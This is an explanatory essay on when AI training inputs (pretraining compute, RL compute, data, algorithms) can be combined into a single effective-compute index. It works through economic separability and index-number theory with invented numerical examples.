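# When several AI training inputs can be collapsed into one effective-compute index

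## What is effective compute, and which inputs does it combine?

Effective compute is a number AI forecasters use to describe how much went into training a model. It is the amount of arithmetic the computers did, multiplied by a factor for the quality of the methods. A model that benefits from better methods therefore counts as if its developers had used more hardware.

A single index is useful because developers can improve a model by buying more chips, finding better data or changing how they train it, and the resulting gains are measured in units that are hard to compare. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) notes that raising test accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than raising it from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five percentage points. If one instead holds performance constant and measures the computation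 needed to reach it, every improvement can be expressed as a ratio, and the ratios can be multiplied together.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text split into short pieces called tokens, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions of the next token. The loss measures the model's prediction error. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. Some loss always remains because text is not fully predictable. The part that more parameters, data or compute can remove is called the reducible loss.

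Training compute is the number of additions and multiplications performed during training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

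After pretraining, developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This also uses compute, much of it to generate the attempts. Training after pretraining (post-training) has become a larger source of progress, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the second International AI Safety Report. *AI software progress*, a collection of analyses by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because the company scaled up post-training on a smaller model. A ranking by raw training compute would therefore place GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

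A scaling law is a curve, fitted to a set of training runs, that gives performance as a function of compute or of the quantities that determine how much compute a run uses. Pretraining usually follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same fraction. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, a reducible loss of 1.00 at 10²³ FLOP falls to 0.89 at 10²⁴ and to 0.79 at 10²⁵.

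RL curves have a different shape. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) plot the share of problems a model solves against the logarithm of compute and fit an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. They found that this shape gave more stable fits than a power law. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the curve usually levels off only late in training, beyond the reach of most RL runs, so a straight line against log compute also fits the observed range closely. Scaling laws summarize measurements, so their reliability depends on the range measured. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

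### Inputs that stand in for one another

Economists would describe this with a production function, which gives the largest output obtainable from each combination of inputs. A factory's inputs might be labour and machines. In this account, an AI model's inputs are pretraining compute, RL compute, data and algorithms. Data covers both the text for pretraining and the tasks and graders for RL. Algorithms are the model's architecture, the optimizer and the training procedure. The term "recipe" refers to everything besides the amount of compute that goes into making a model, including the algorithms and the choice of data.

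The economic reading is already common in the literature, though papers differ in which inputs they include. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses data, training compute and model size, and calculates how easily one input in each pair can replace the other at constant performance. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) includes only compute and data.

Most of the argument relies on two terms from production theory. An isoquant is the set of input combinations that give the same performance. The marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the amount of one input that replaces a small unit of another while performance stays constant. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's exam score depends only on the product of its units of pretraining compute and its units of RL compute, with data and algorithms held fixed. All three rows below are then on the same isoquant,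 since each product is 1,600.

| Pretraining compute | RL compute | Extra pretraining compute that makes up for losing one unit of RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | about 4 |
| 40 | 40 | about 1 |
| 20 | 80 | about 0.25 |

The last column is the MRS. A unit of RL compute is worth four units of pretraining compute where RL compute is scarce, but only a quarter of a unit where it is plentiful. So even under this simple rule, the two kinds of compute can't be added at a fixed exchange rate, though their product still determines the score. The rule is crude, because it gives a model with no RL a score of zero, and real pretrained models score above that.

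Real isoquants can also have a limit beyond which more compute cannot make up for less data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* uses a scaling law in which loss has one term that shrinks with compute and another that shrinks with data. If the data is held fixed, no amount of compute can bring the loss below the data term.

### Two definitions of the same number

Effective compute is usually defined as A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute in FLOP. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) describes this product as software times physical compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so if the requirement falls to a third, A triples.

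The other definition is operational, and it is the one that gives the number its meaning. A new model's effective compute is the training compute that a reference recipe, such as the best practice of some past year, would need to match the model's performance. In practice, one finds that performance on the reference recipe's scaling curve and reads off the corresponding compute.

The curve with the invented exponent shows how the definitions fit together. An old model, built with the reference recipe, took 10²³ FLOP and has a reducible loss of 1.00. A new model takes 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much, and its recipe is three times better, meaning that it reaches any given loss with a third of the compute. By the product definition the new model gets credit for 10 × 3 = 30 times the old one's effective compute. By the operational definition one looks at its loss, which is 0.84, and asks where the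 reference recipe would get to 0.84. The answer is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, again 30 times the old model's budget. (Curves this flat are unforgiving: a loss worse by a mere 0.01 would have turned the 30 into about 24.)

The two answers agreed because the factor of three was assumed to hold at any given loss. That factor is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new recipe cuts the compute needed to match an old recipe's performance. Developers would often measure it in small runs, perhaps at 10²¹ FLOP, and then apply it to the big one. If the gain had grown to 5 by the time the new model reached 10²⁴ FLOP, the operational answer would be 50, or 15 if the gain had shrunk to 1.5. The product would still be 30. On a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute, the product form requires a better recipe to shift the curve sideways by the same distance at every level of performance.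 Epoch AI draws this picture in its explanation of the concept and warns that parallel lines are a simplification.

### Where the idea came from

Ho and colleagues trace the idea of effective compute back through several earlier works to Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown compared later image classifiers with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. They trained the later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet-b0 could do this with 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half the arithmetic per pass. The compute required had halved every 16 months on average.

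They counted operations rather than money because the price of training also falls with cheaper cloud services, newer chips and fuller use of the hardware. At another accuracy target, the FLOP required had fallen 10-fold, while the best price in a public contest had fallen 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The 44-fold gain still depends on a judgment about the baseline. AlexNet was very close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

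Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold, and Hernandez and Brown measured a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They multiplied the two and concluded that effective training compute had grown 7.5 million times. They rightly called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, since the 25 came from matching a 2012 network on one image task and the 300,000 came from much larger runs on quite different problems. They had some grounds for thinking the efficiency gain did not depend on how it was measured, because the compute needed to reach a more demanding level of image accuracy fell at nearly the same rate, halving every 17 months. They also thought 25 was probably too low for the frontier, partly because efficiency in machine translation had risen 61-fold in only three years.

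Davidson used the product in a model of how fast AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. He defines effective compute in the largest training run as software quality times computation per dollar times dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the three. In his illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Ho and colleagues applied the measurement to language models. From more than 200 evaluations, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

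Those figures are now out of date. Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates the gain from better software at around 10 times per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. The estimate is meant to cover post-training as well as pretraining. The interval deserves more attention than the central estimate, because over two years the low end would multiply effective compute by 4 and the high end by 2,500, even with no extra chips. Ho describes the evidence as shoddy, citing sparse public data on training compute and doubtful statistical assumptions.

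### What goes into the bundle

Definitions of effective compute differ most in how they treat data. In Hernandez and Brown's thought experiment, someone scales up a 2012 model with more compute, more parameters, some tuning and enough additional data to avoid overfitting (memorizing the examples instead of learning from them). Data grows with compute at no extra cost. Davidson's framework models software and compute but not data or RL environments, which he lists as a limitation. Epoch AI counts better data as part of software. Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the measured gains, so he thinks "algorithmic progress" is something of a misnomer. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as an input separate from effective compute.

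How to count RL compute is even less settled. One can add its FLOP to pretraining FLOP in T, or treat RL as an improvement in the recipe that raises A. In the toy table above, adding the FLOP would be an error, because 80 plus 20 and 40 plus 40 give different totals but the same score. Developers also publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to work out a reliable trend.

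Agreeing on a convention cannot make inputs substitute for one another if they do not. Writing capability as a function of A × T alone, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, assumes that a recipe three times better reaches the same capability with one-third of the compute. It assumes this holds for a small run and for one a million times larger, whatever the data and whatever the split between pretraining and RL. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) adopt this product form, so in their model a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by as much as a 1% increase in training compute does. They note that this relies on algorithmic progress being the same at every scale, and they cite evidence against this assumption from Gundlach and colleagues (2025).

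The product form is therefore a testable hypothesis about marginal rates of substitution. Researchers can train an old recipe and a new one at several scales, with more and less data, and check whether the factor between them stays constant. Since the 1940s, economists have studied the conditions under which one number can replace several inputs in a production function without loss, and those conditions show which comparisons to make.

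## When can several inputs be replaced by one number?

One number can replace a group of inputs when the rates at which those inputs substitute for one another do not depend on anything outside the group. Economists call this condition weak separability. Frondel and Schmidt (2008), in *Separability*, trace it to Masazo Sono in 1945 and Wassily Leontief in 1947, who reached it independently. Much of the later work concerns consumers, who turn goods into satisfaction, but the same mathematics applies to producers, who turn inputs into output.

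### Leontief's theorem

Suppose a model's performance F depends on three inputs, x₁, x₂ and z, and an analyst wants to merge x₁ and x₂. Leontief (1947), in *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships*, established when the merger loses nothing:

F(x₁, x₂, z) = G(h(x₁, x₂), z) if and only if the MRS between x₁ and x₂ does not depend on z.

Here h is the index, and G converts the index and z into performance. The theorem applies to smooth functions in which more of any input raises performance. It assumes nothing about returns to scale, so doubling every input may more than double performance or fall well short of doubling it. Brown (1980), in *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates*, counts this as one of the theorem's main advantages.

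One direction of the proof is a cancellation. The MRS is the ratio of two marginal products, where the marginal product of an input is the extra performance from a small additional amount of it. If F has the form G(h, z), a little more x₁ raises h, and the rise in h raises performance at a rate that may well depend on z. A little more x₂ also works through h, at the same rate. Dividing one marginal product by the other removes that rate, and z goes with it:

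(∂G/∂h × ∂h/∂x₁) ÷ (∂G/∂h × ∂h/∂x₂) = (∂h/∂x₁) ÷ (∂h/∂x₂).

For the other direction, we can hold z at one level and draw the isoquants for x₁ and x₂, whose slope is the MRS. If the slope at every point is the same for all levels of z, then so are the curves, and changing z only changes the performance that goes with each curve. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* picks any reference level of z and uses performance at that level as the index for each curve. Two mixes with the same index lie on the same curve, so they also give the same performance at any other level of z. The index and z are therefore enough to determine F.

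Two invented rules for calculating a score show the difference. Let P be pretraining compute, R be RL compute and D be data, each in arbitrary units. If the score is (P + 2R) × D, more data raises the contribution of both kinds of compute in the same proportion. If the score is P + R × D, more data raises only the contribution of RL compute, as might happen if D counted tasks with graders. The table gives the scores of two mixes of compute under each rule.

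| Data | (P + 2R) × D, with P = 80, R = 20 | (P + 2R) × D, with P = 40, R = 40 | P + R × D, with P = 80, R = 20 | P + R × D, with P = 40, R = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 240 | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 480 | 480 | 160 | 200 |

Under (P + 2R) × D, a unit of RL compute is worth two units of pretraining compute however much data there is, so the index is P + 2R, and both mixes score 120. Under P + R × D, a unit of RL compute is worth D units of pretraining compute, so the mix with more pretraining gives better results when data is scarce and worse results when data is plentiful. No number calculated from P and R alone can reproduce this, because its ranking of the two mixes can't change with the amount of data.

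The exchange rate inside the group may vary, as long as it doesn't depend on the outside input. For example, the rule P × R × D, which adds data to the earlier exam-score rule, passes the test even though its MRS falls from 4 to 0.25 as the mix shifts towards RL.

*Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975) states the condition without calculus, in the wording of the economist W. M. Gorman: the ordering of the mixes, conditional on the outside input, is the same at every level of that input. A developer could test this by training two mixes with little data, training them again with a lot, and checking whether the better one stays better. One clear reversal is enough to rule out an index. Agreement is weaker evidence, and it is no evidence at all if one mix has more of every input, so the most useful pairs to train are those that perform almost equally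 well.

Bergstrom gives an example where the grouping fails. A commuter prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of gasoline a week, but prefers the bicycle if she has none, because gasoline complements the car and not the bicycle. In P + R × D, RL compute corresponds to the car and graded tasks to the gasoline.

Even if one group of inputs can't be replaced by a single number, another group might be. In P + R × D, the exchange rate between R and D is D/R regardless of the amount of pretraining, so RL compute and tasks form a valid group with the index R × D. An analyst who accepted this rule could treat R × D as the quantity of RL training and add it to pretraining compute, but could not combine pretraining compute and RL compute into a single quantity of compute.

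### Production in two stages

In 1955, Robert Solow considered when the condition could be expected to hold in practice for capital goods. The aim was to replace a list of machines with one quantity of capital, with labour as the outside input. According to Brown, Solow's answer was that the condition holds when production has two stages and the first stage makes an intermediate good from the grouped inputs alone. In Solow's example, two kinds of generating equipment produce electricity, which is combined with labour to produce the final output. Generating capacity is then an index of the equipment, because the equipment affects final output only through the power it supplies.

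The index requires that the generators alone produce the electricity. If one kind of generator breaks down often and the same workforce has to repair it, labour enters the first stage, and that generator is worth more to a plant with many workers than to one with few. The index then fails, even though the plant still makes electricity first and the final product afterwards. In AI, the closest equivalent to Solow's electricity is the base model, the network produced by pretraining. It qualifies as an intermediate good only if a single number captures everything about it that matters to later training.

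Solow doubted that the condition often holds, even approximately. It holds most easily for brick and wooden buildings, or aluminium and steel fixtures, because the two items in each pair are effectively the same input. Brown expects the rate of substitution between bulldozers and trucks, or between classroom amplifiers and desks, to depend on the amount of labour. An amplifier may be worth many desks to a school with one teacher and a large hall, but hardly any to a school with a teacher for every ten pupils. In 1976 Solow wrote that he had invoked the formal conditions to suggest how hopeless it was to justify an aggregate production function formally, not because he hoped they would apply.

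This judgment is about machinery, and no one had measured the exchange rates between amplifiers and desks. It still seems the right starting point for AI inputs, which complement one another at least as obviously as bulldozers and drivers do. Anyone who merges AI inputs into one number should be able to point to an intermediate good or an experiment that justifies it.

### The index that always exists

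Leontief's condition restricts a group of inputs only when there are inputs outside the group. If the analyst puts every input in the group and cares about a single output, the condition holds automatically. In Bergstrom's construction, the index is the output at a fixed level of the outside inputs. With no outside inputs, the index is just the output, so h is F itself and G leaves it unchanged. This works for any number of inputs, however irregular the function. For example, P + R × D has no index of P and R alone, but the score itself is an index of P, R and D.

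The operational definition of effective compute uses this index, with the score converted into units of the reference recipe's compute. Suppose the reference recipe scores one point per unit of compute. The model with 40 units of each kind of compute and 4 units of data scored 200 under P + R × D, so its effective compute is 200. Every model whose performance falls within the range of the reference curve gets a number this way, and ranking models by effective compute gives the same order as ranking them by performance.

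Being able to assign an effective compute to every model is not evidence that its inputs can be replaced by one number. A smooth relation between performance and effective compute is not evidence either if both come from the same test, because plotting one against the other just reproduces the reference curve.

Forecasters need something stronger because they predict performance from inputs. They know roughly how many chips a developer will have, guess how much methods will improve, and want the effective compute of a model that does not yet exist. They can't use the model's score as the index, since the score is what they are trying to forecast, so they need a formula for h. The usual one is A × T, algorithmic efficiency times training compute. If the index excludes data, as Cunningham and colleagues' does, separability requires that better algorithms substitute for more compute at the same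 rate whether a developer has little data or plenty.

Leaving out an input causes no error as long as that input stays constant. In the middle row of the table, where D is 2, P + R × D equals P + 2R, so training more models at two units of data could not show which rule is correct. A forecaster who leaves out RL environments, as Davidson's framework does, assumes either that separability holds or that developers will keep using environments at the same level, or in the same proportion to other inputs, as when the forecaster fitted the formula.

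Even when an index includes every input, separability is still a restrictive condition if the analyst applies the same index to several outputs or builds it from smaller indexes.

### One index for several outputs

People rarely care about a single test score. In an invented example, a model scores P² × R on a general knowledge exam and P × R² on a mathematics exam. Both scores rise with pretraining compute (P) and RL compute (R), but pretraining counts for more in general knowledge and RL counts for more in mathematics.

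| Compute mix | General knowledge (P² × R) | Mathematics (P × R²) |
|---|---|---|
| P = 80, R = 20 | 128,000 | 32,000 |
| P = 40, R = 40 | 64,000 | 64,000 |

Each exam has its own index, since its score can serve as one. No single index works for both exams, because it would have to be higher for the mix with more pretraining to account for the knowledge scores, and lower for that same mix to account for the mathematics scores.

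The general condition is that the outputs share the same isoquants. If the knowledge and mathematics scores both rise with one index h, each score is constant exactly where h is constant, so their isoquants coincide. Conversely, if their isoquants coincide and more of every input raises both scores, the analyst can use either score as the index and write the other as an increasing function of it. This means the MRS between any two inputs must be the same for every output at every point. The example fails this condition at every mix of inputs, because replacing a unit of RL compute takes four times as much pretraining compute in mathematics as in general knowledge.

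Two exam scores can have the same isoquants even if one rises steeply with the index and the other barely changes. For example, a score of (P × R)³ and a score equal to the square root of P × R have identical isoquants, so the index P × R works for both.

This is Leontief's condition again, with the choice of exam replacing the outside input. Gorman's version also applies directly, so the mixes must rank in the same order on every exam.

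When the condition fails, the same model has more than one effective compute. Suppose the reference recipe splits its compute equally between pretraining and RL. With 100 units, it would score 125,000 on both exams. The model with 80 units of pretraining and 20 of RL also used 100 units, but even without measurement error, its knowledge score matches that of a reference model with about 101 units, and its mathematics score matches that of one with about 63.

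Combining the exams into one composite score gives an index, because a single output always has one, but the ranking of training mixes can then depend on how the exams are weighted. Adding the two scores puts the mix with more pretraining ahead by 160,000 to 128,000, while counting mathematics three times puts the balanced mix ahead by 256,000 to 224,000. The effective compute calculated from a composite therefore depends on both the model and the chosen weights. It can't be used to recover how the model will do on any one exam unless the component scores already share isoquants.

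### Overlapping groups

An analyst may also want an index of effective data, meaning the amount of some standard data that would produce the same performance as the developer's actual data. Effective compute and effective data can be used together if each input belongs to only one of them. For example, one index could combine pretraining and RL compute, and the other could combine different kinds of text. Performance could then be any function of the two indices. Blackorby and colleagues note that with two groups, separability does not require the function to be a sum.

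Grouping inputs becomes a problem when one input belongs to two groups, as RL compute arguably does. It is compute because it runs on the same chips as pretraining, but it could also count as data because most of it goes into generating attempts that the model then learns from. An analyst might therefore combine P and R into effective compute, and R and D into effective data.

Gorman worked out what this implies in *The Structure of Utility Functions* (1968). If {P, R} is separable from D, and {R, D} is separable from P, then

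F(P, R, D) = Φ(a(P) + b(R) + c(D)),

where Φ is an increasing function. Performance is a sum of separate contributions, up to a relabelling of the scale. Economists describe such a function as additive up to a monotone transformation. The product P × R × D qualifies, since its logarithm is a sum.

For smooth functions, the proof considers how much R the developer needs to stay on one isoquant as P and D vary. A little more P lowers the required R at a rate α. This is an exchange rate within {P, R}, so it depends only on P and R. Likewise, a little more D lowers the required R at a rate β that depends only on R and D. Raising P and then D must lead to the same R as raising D and then P, which is possible only if a change in R changes α and β by the same proportion. That proportion can depend only on R, because α does not depend on D and β does not depend on P. So α is a function of P times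 a function of R, and β is a function of D times the same function of R. The marginal products of P, R and D are then in the ratio of a function of P to a function of R to a function of D, as they are when output depends on a sum of one function of each input.

The analyst has also accepted a third group that nobody proposed, P and D, because in a sum the exchange rate between P and D cannot depend on R. Bergstrom credits Gérard Debreu with the general result that, with at least three inputs that matter, a function is additive in this sense exactly when every subset of the inputs is separable from the rest. Neither rule in the first table meets this condition. (P + 2R) × D allows an index of P and R but none of R and D, because the exchange rate between RL compute and data changes with the amount of pretraining. P + R × D allows an index of R and D but none of P and R. An analyst who thinks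 that more graded tasks make RL compute more valuable relative to pretraining compute has to give up one of the overlapping indexes.

With an additive form, we can calculate what share of the progress between two models came from data, measured on the additive scale. This share is the same for every additive version of a given ordering because, as *The Separability Theorems* (2017) explains, all such versions are increasing linear transformations of one another. The share also doesn't depend on whether we count the extra data or the extra compute first, whereas without additivity it can.

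Gorman's theorem requires the groups to be strictly separable, so that an improvement within a group always improves performance. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which the theorem fails without this condition. Bottlenecks could violate it in practice. If performance equalled the smallest of P, R and D, both groups would have an index in a loose sense, the smaller of their two members, but no sum would reproduce the rule, because extra data would sometimes help and sometimes do nothing. The standard proofs also assume that any mix of the grouped inputs can occur with any level of the others, an assumption Bergstrom makes explicitly. It is doubtful for RL, where a developer with no tasks cannot spend the compute at all.

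Overlap has a more drastic consequence when the shared input is algorithmic efficiency, A. Suppose an analyst defines effective compute as A × T and effective data as A × D, and treats each as a valid index. Doubling A then has the same effect as doubling T or doubling D. So doubling T has the same effect as doubling D at every scale, and performance can depend only on the product A × T × D. A developer that lost nine-tenths of its data could always compensate by using ten times the compute. This contradicts scaling laws in which data sets a floor on the model's loss, such as the one in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*.

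The analyst can avoid this by using two efficiency factors, A₁ for compute and A₂ for data. The groups then no longer overlap, and performance can take the form G(A₁ × T, A₂ × D) with no restriction on how compute and data combine, but "algorithmic progress" is no longer a single rate. An optimizer that gets more out of each operation would raise A₁, while a training procedure that gets more out of each document would raise A₂. An improvement that did both would need two measurements.

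## When does the number behave like a quantity of compute?

A separable group of inputs has many indexes, and most of them do not behave like quantities. For example, P × R, its square root and its cube all rank mixes of pretraining compute (P) and RL compute (R) in the same order. If the product is the index, a developer with 80 units of P and 20 of R has an index of 1,600. A developer with twice as much of both has an index of 6,400, which is four times as high for only twice the compute.

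An index of compute needs two properties that separability does not guarantee. Doubling every input should double the index, and the ratio between two models ("30 times as much effective compute") should be the same whichever yardstick the analyst uses. Forecasters rely on both properties when they add the growth rate of hardware to that of software and extrapolate the sum.

### Doubling every input

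Economists call a function homogeneous of degree one if multiplying all its inputs by some factor k multiplies its value by k:

h(kP, kR) = k × h(P, R).

P × R fails this test, but its square root passes. For example, doubling P and R from 80 and 20 to 160 and 40 doubles the square root from 40 to 80. A function is homothetic if applying some increasing function to its values makes it homogeneous of degree one. Taking the square root does this for P × R, so P × R is homothetic.

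Homotheticity is a property of the isoquants, not of the numbers attached to them. Chambers's *Homotheticity as a Translation Property* describes the isoquants of a homothetic technology as enlargements of a single reference isoquant, and traces the concept to the economist Ronald Shephard in 1953. If we double every point on one isoquant, we get another isoquant. The slope is the same along any ray from the origin, so the MRS depends only on the proportions of the inputs. Under P × R, a unit of RL compute is worth four units of pretraining compute when P is 80 and R is 20, and also when P is 800 and R is 200.

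Changing this rule to P × (10 + R) gives a model with no RL a score of 10P instead of zero, but it removes the property. A unit of RL compute is now worth P/(10 + R) units of pretraining compute. This exchange rate is 2.7 when P is 80 and R is 20, but 3.8 when P is 800 and R is 200, even though the proportions are the same.

The difference affects how a developer should split a larger compute budget. A given score costs least at the mix where the MRS equals the ratio of the two prices. If the MRS depends only on proportions, the same proportions are best at every scale, and the expansion path is a straight line from the origin. If putting half of compute into RL is best at 10²³ FLOP, it is also best at 10²⁶. Under P × (10 + R), with equal prices, the best mix has ten more units of pretraining than of RL, so the expansion path is a straight line that does not start at the origin. The best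 share for RL is zero with a budget of 10 units, a third with 30, and 45% with 110.

If the best proportions of inputs change with scale while relative prices stay the same, the technology is not homothetic. Constant proportions are weaker evidence that it is homothetic, because they test the exchange rate between inputs at only one ratio of inputs.

### Setting the total before the split

With an index that is homogeneous of degree one, the cheapest way to get twice as much of it is to buy twice the cheapest bundle. Diewert (1980), in *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital*, sets out the consequence, which is part of a body of results that economists call duality. The minimum cost splits into a price and a quantity:

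cost = c(p, r) × h,

where p and r are the prices of the two inputs and c is the cost of one unit of the index.

Suppose a unit of pretraining compute costs 1, a unit of RL compute costs 4, and the index is the square root of P × R, where P and R are the quantities of each. The developer gets the highest index by spending equally on the two, and a unit of the index then costs 4. A budget of 160 buys 40 units of the index, from 80 units of pretraining compute and 20 of RL compute. If the price of RL compute falls to 1, a unit of the index costs 2, and the same budget buys 80 units. The price of effective compute has halved and its quantity has doubled, so price times quantity still equals the 160 spent.

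This lets an organization decide in two steps. In the 1950s Robert Strotz described a consumer who first divides income among branches such as food and housing, then spends each branch's allotment without looking at purchases in the others. Blackorby and colleagues give separate conditions for the two steps. The second needs only weak separability, which lets a training team that knows its compute budget and the prices of both kinds of compute choose the split between them without knowing how much data the laboratory has bought. The first step requires more, because management needs a single price for compute as a whole that does not depend on how much compute it buys. Such prices exist if each group of inputs is homothetic. The laboratory can then weigh compute against data using one price for each, and leave the split within compute to the training team.

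Gorman found that the first step is possible without homotheticity when the groups contribute additively and take a particular form. But Blackorby and colleagues show that separable groups must be homothetic if the price index times the quantity index is to equal spending in each group.

No such price exists under P × (10 + R). At equal prices of 1, the minimum cost is 30 for a score of 400 and 110 for a score of 3,600, a ratio of 3.7. If RL compute costs 4 instead, the minimum costs are 40 and 200, a ratio of 5. Relabelling the scores cannot help, since no single set of labels can put the two models both 3.7 and 5 times apart. Economists call this ratio of minimum costs the Allen quantity index. According to an IMF chapter on index numbers, it is well defined even without homotheticity, so it still exists here, but its value depends on the prices.

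Brown points out that the split into price and quantity requires both a homothetic technology and prices that do not depend on the buyer's own purchases. This assumption about prices looks doubtful for the biggest AI companies, which may buy enough chips to push up the price.

Analysts rarely know the function h, but Diewert describes formulas that recover the growth of the index from prices and quantities if the buyer minimizes cost. One of them, the Törnqvist index, raises each input's growth factor to the power of that input's average share of spending and multiplies the results. In the example with a budget of 160, each kind of compute takes half the spending in both periods. Pretraining compute stays at 80 and RL compute grows fourfold, so the formula gives the correct growth factor, 1 × √4 = 2, without using the rule behind the scores.

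This method is mostly unavailable in AI because outsiders do not know how developers divide their spending between pretraining and RL, and a better algorithm has no market price per unit. So forecasters have to compare models by what they can do.

### The Malmquist index

The Swedish economist and statistician Sten Malmquist laid the foundations in 1953 for a way of comparing bundles of inputs without prices. Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers and the Measurement of Input, Output*, developed it into the indexes that now carry his name. For the input index, the analyst picks a reference level of performance and finds how far each bundle could shrink, with its proportions unchanged, and still reach that level. In the notation of Färe, Mizobuchi and Zelenyuk (2019), in *Hicks Neutrality and Homotheticity in Technologies with Multiple Inputs and Multiple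 Outputs*, D(y, x) is the largest number by which one can divide the bundle x and still produce y. The Malmquist input index of bundle x₁ relative to bundle x₀ is

D(y, x₁) ÷ D(y, x₀).

A bundle that could shrink to a quarter of its size and still reach the reference level counts as twice as large as one that could shrink only to half. If a bundle falls short of the reference level, D is below one and the bundle has to grow to reach it.

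Model A uses 20 units of pretraining (P) and 10 of RL (R), while model B uses 40 units of pretraining and no RL. Both score 400 under P × (10 + R).

| Reference score | Model A's inputs, scaled to reach it | Model B's inputs, scaled to reach it | A's inputs relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 and 5 (half) | 15 and 0 (three-eighths) | 0.75 |
| 400 | 20 and 10 (unchanged) | 40 and 0 (unchanged) | 1 |
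| 1,200 | 40 and 20 (twice) | 120 and 0 (three times) | 1.5 |
| 2,400 | 60 and 30 (three times) | 240 and 0 (six times) | 2 |

Model A can correctly be said to have used three-quarters as much input as model B, the same amount, or twice as much, depending on which bundle of inputs is scaled up for the comparison. Scaling up a bundle that contains some RL raises both factors in the rule, while scaling up a bundle without RL raises only one.

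Färe and colleagues note that homotheticity removes this dependence. For a homothetic technology,

D(y, x) = D(1, x) ÷ H(y),

where H depends only on the level of performance and 1 stands for some fixed level. When we divide one bundle's D by another's, H(y) cancels, and the index is the same for every reference isoquant.

The converse also holds. If the index does not depend on y, then D(y, x) ÷ D(y, x₀) equals D(1, x) ÷ D(1, x₀) for every bundle x. Multiplying both sides by D(y, x₀) shows that D(y, x) equals D(1, x) times D(y, x₀) ÷ D(1, x₀). Since x₀ is fixed, this factor depends only on y, which gives the homothetic form. So the measured ratio is independent of the reference isoquant exactly when the technology is homothetic.

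When two yardsticks give different values, economists often average them. Caves and colleagues show that for translog technologies, a flexible family in which the logarithm of output is a quadratic function of the logarithms of the inputs, the Törnqvist input index equals the mean of two Malmquist indexes. Averaging is a reasonable compromise when the two values nearly agree, but averaging 0.75 and 2 would hide the disagreement.

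### A reference recipe as the yardstick

Effective compute also measures a model against a reference, but the reference is a training recipe instead of an isoquant. It is closest to the Allen index, with compute replacing cost and the recipe replacing the reference prices.

The algebra of the Malmquist index also applies here. Let K(s, y) be the compute that recipe s needs to reach performance y. The index compares two models with performance y₀ and y₁ by the ratio K(s, y₁) ÷ K(s, y₀). This ratio is the same for every recipe if and only if K is the product of one factor that depends only on the recipe and another that depends only on the performance. The compute requirements of any two recipes then differ by the same factor at every level of performance, so the better recipe is compute-augmenting. Färe and colleagues call the corresponding property of technical change Hicks input neutrality.

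Scaling laws give a sense of how much can go wrong. Suppose the reference recipe's reducible loss is B × C⁻ᵍ, where C is compute and B and g are constants. To halve the loss, the recipe needs to raise Cᵍ by a factor of two, so it needs

2^(1/g)

times as much compute. B has dropped out. Two reference recipes that differ only in B give the same ratio, however much worse one of them is, but a difference in g changes everything.

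*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports g = 0.093 from training small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. It contrasts this with the 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues obtained in 2022 for the Chinchilla scaling law. The table converts the same improvements with both exponents.

| Reducible loss falls to | Extra compute at g = 0.093 | Extra compute at g = 0.154 |
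|---|---|---|
| 90% of its old value | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 50% | about 1,700 times | about 90 times |
| 25% | about 3 million times | about 8,100 times |

Halving the reducible loss is a 1,700-fold gain in effective compute on one yardstick and a 90-fold gain on the other. If the halving took five years, effective compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year on the first yardstick and 2.5 on the second. The yardsticks rank the models in the same order and differ only in the distances between them.

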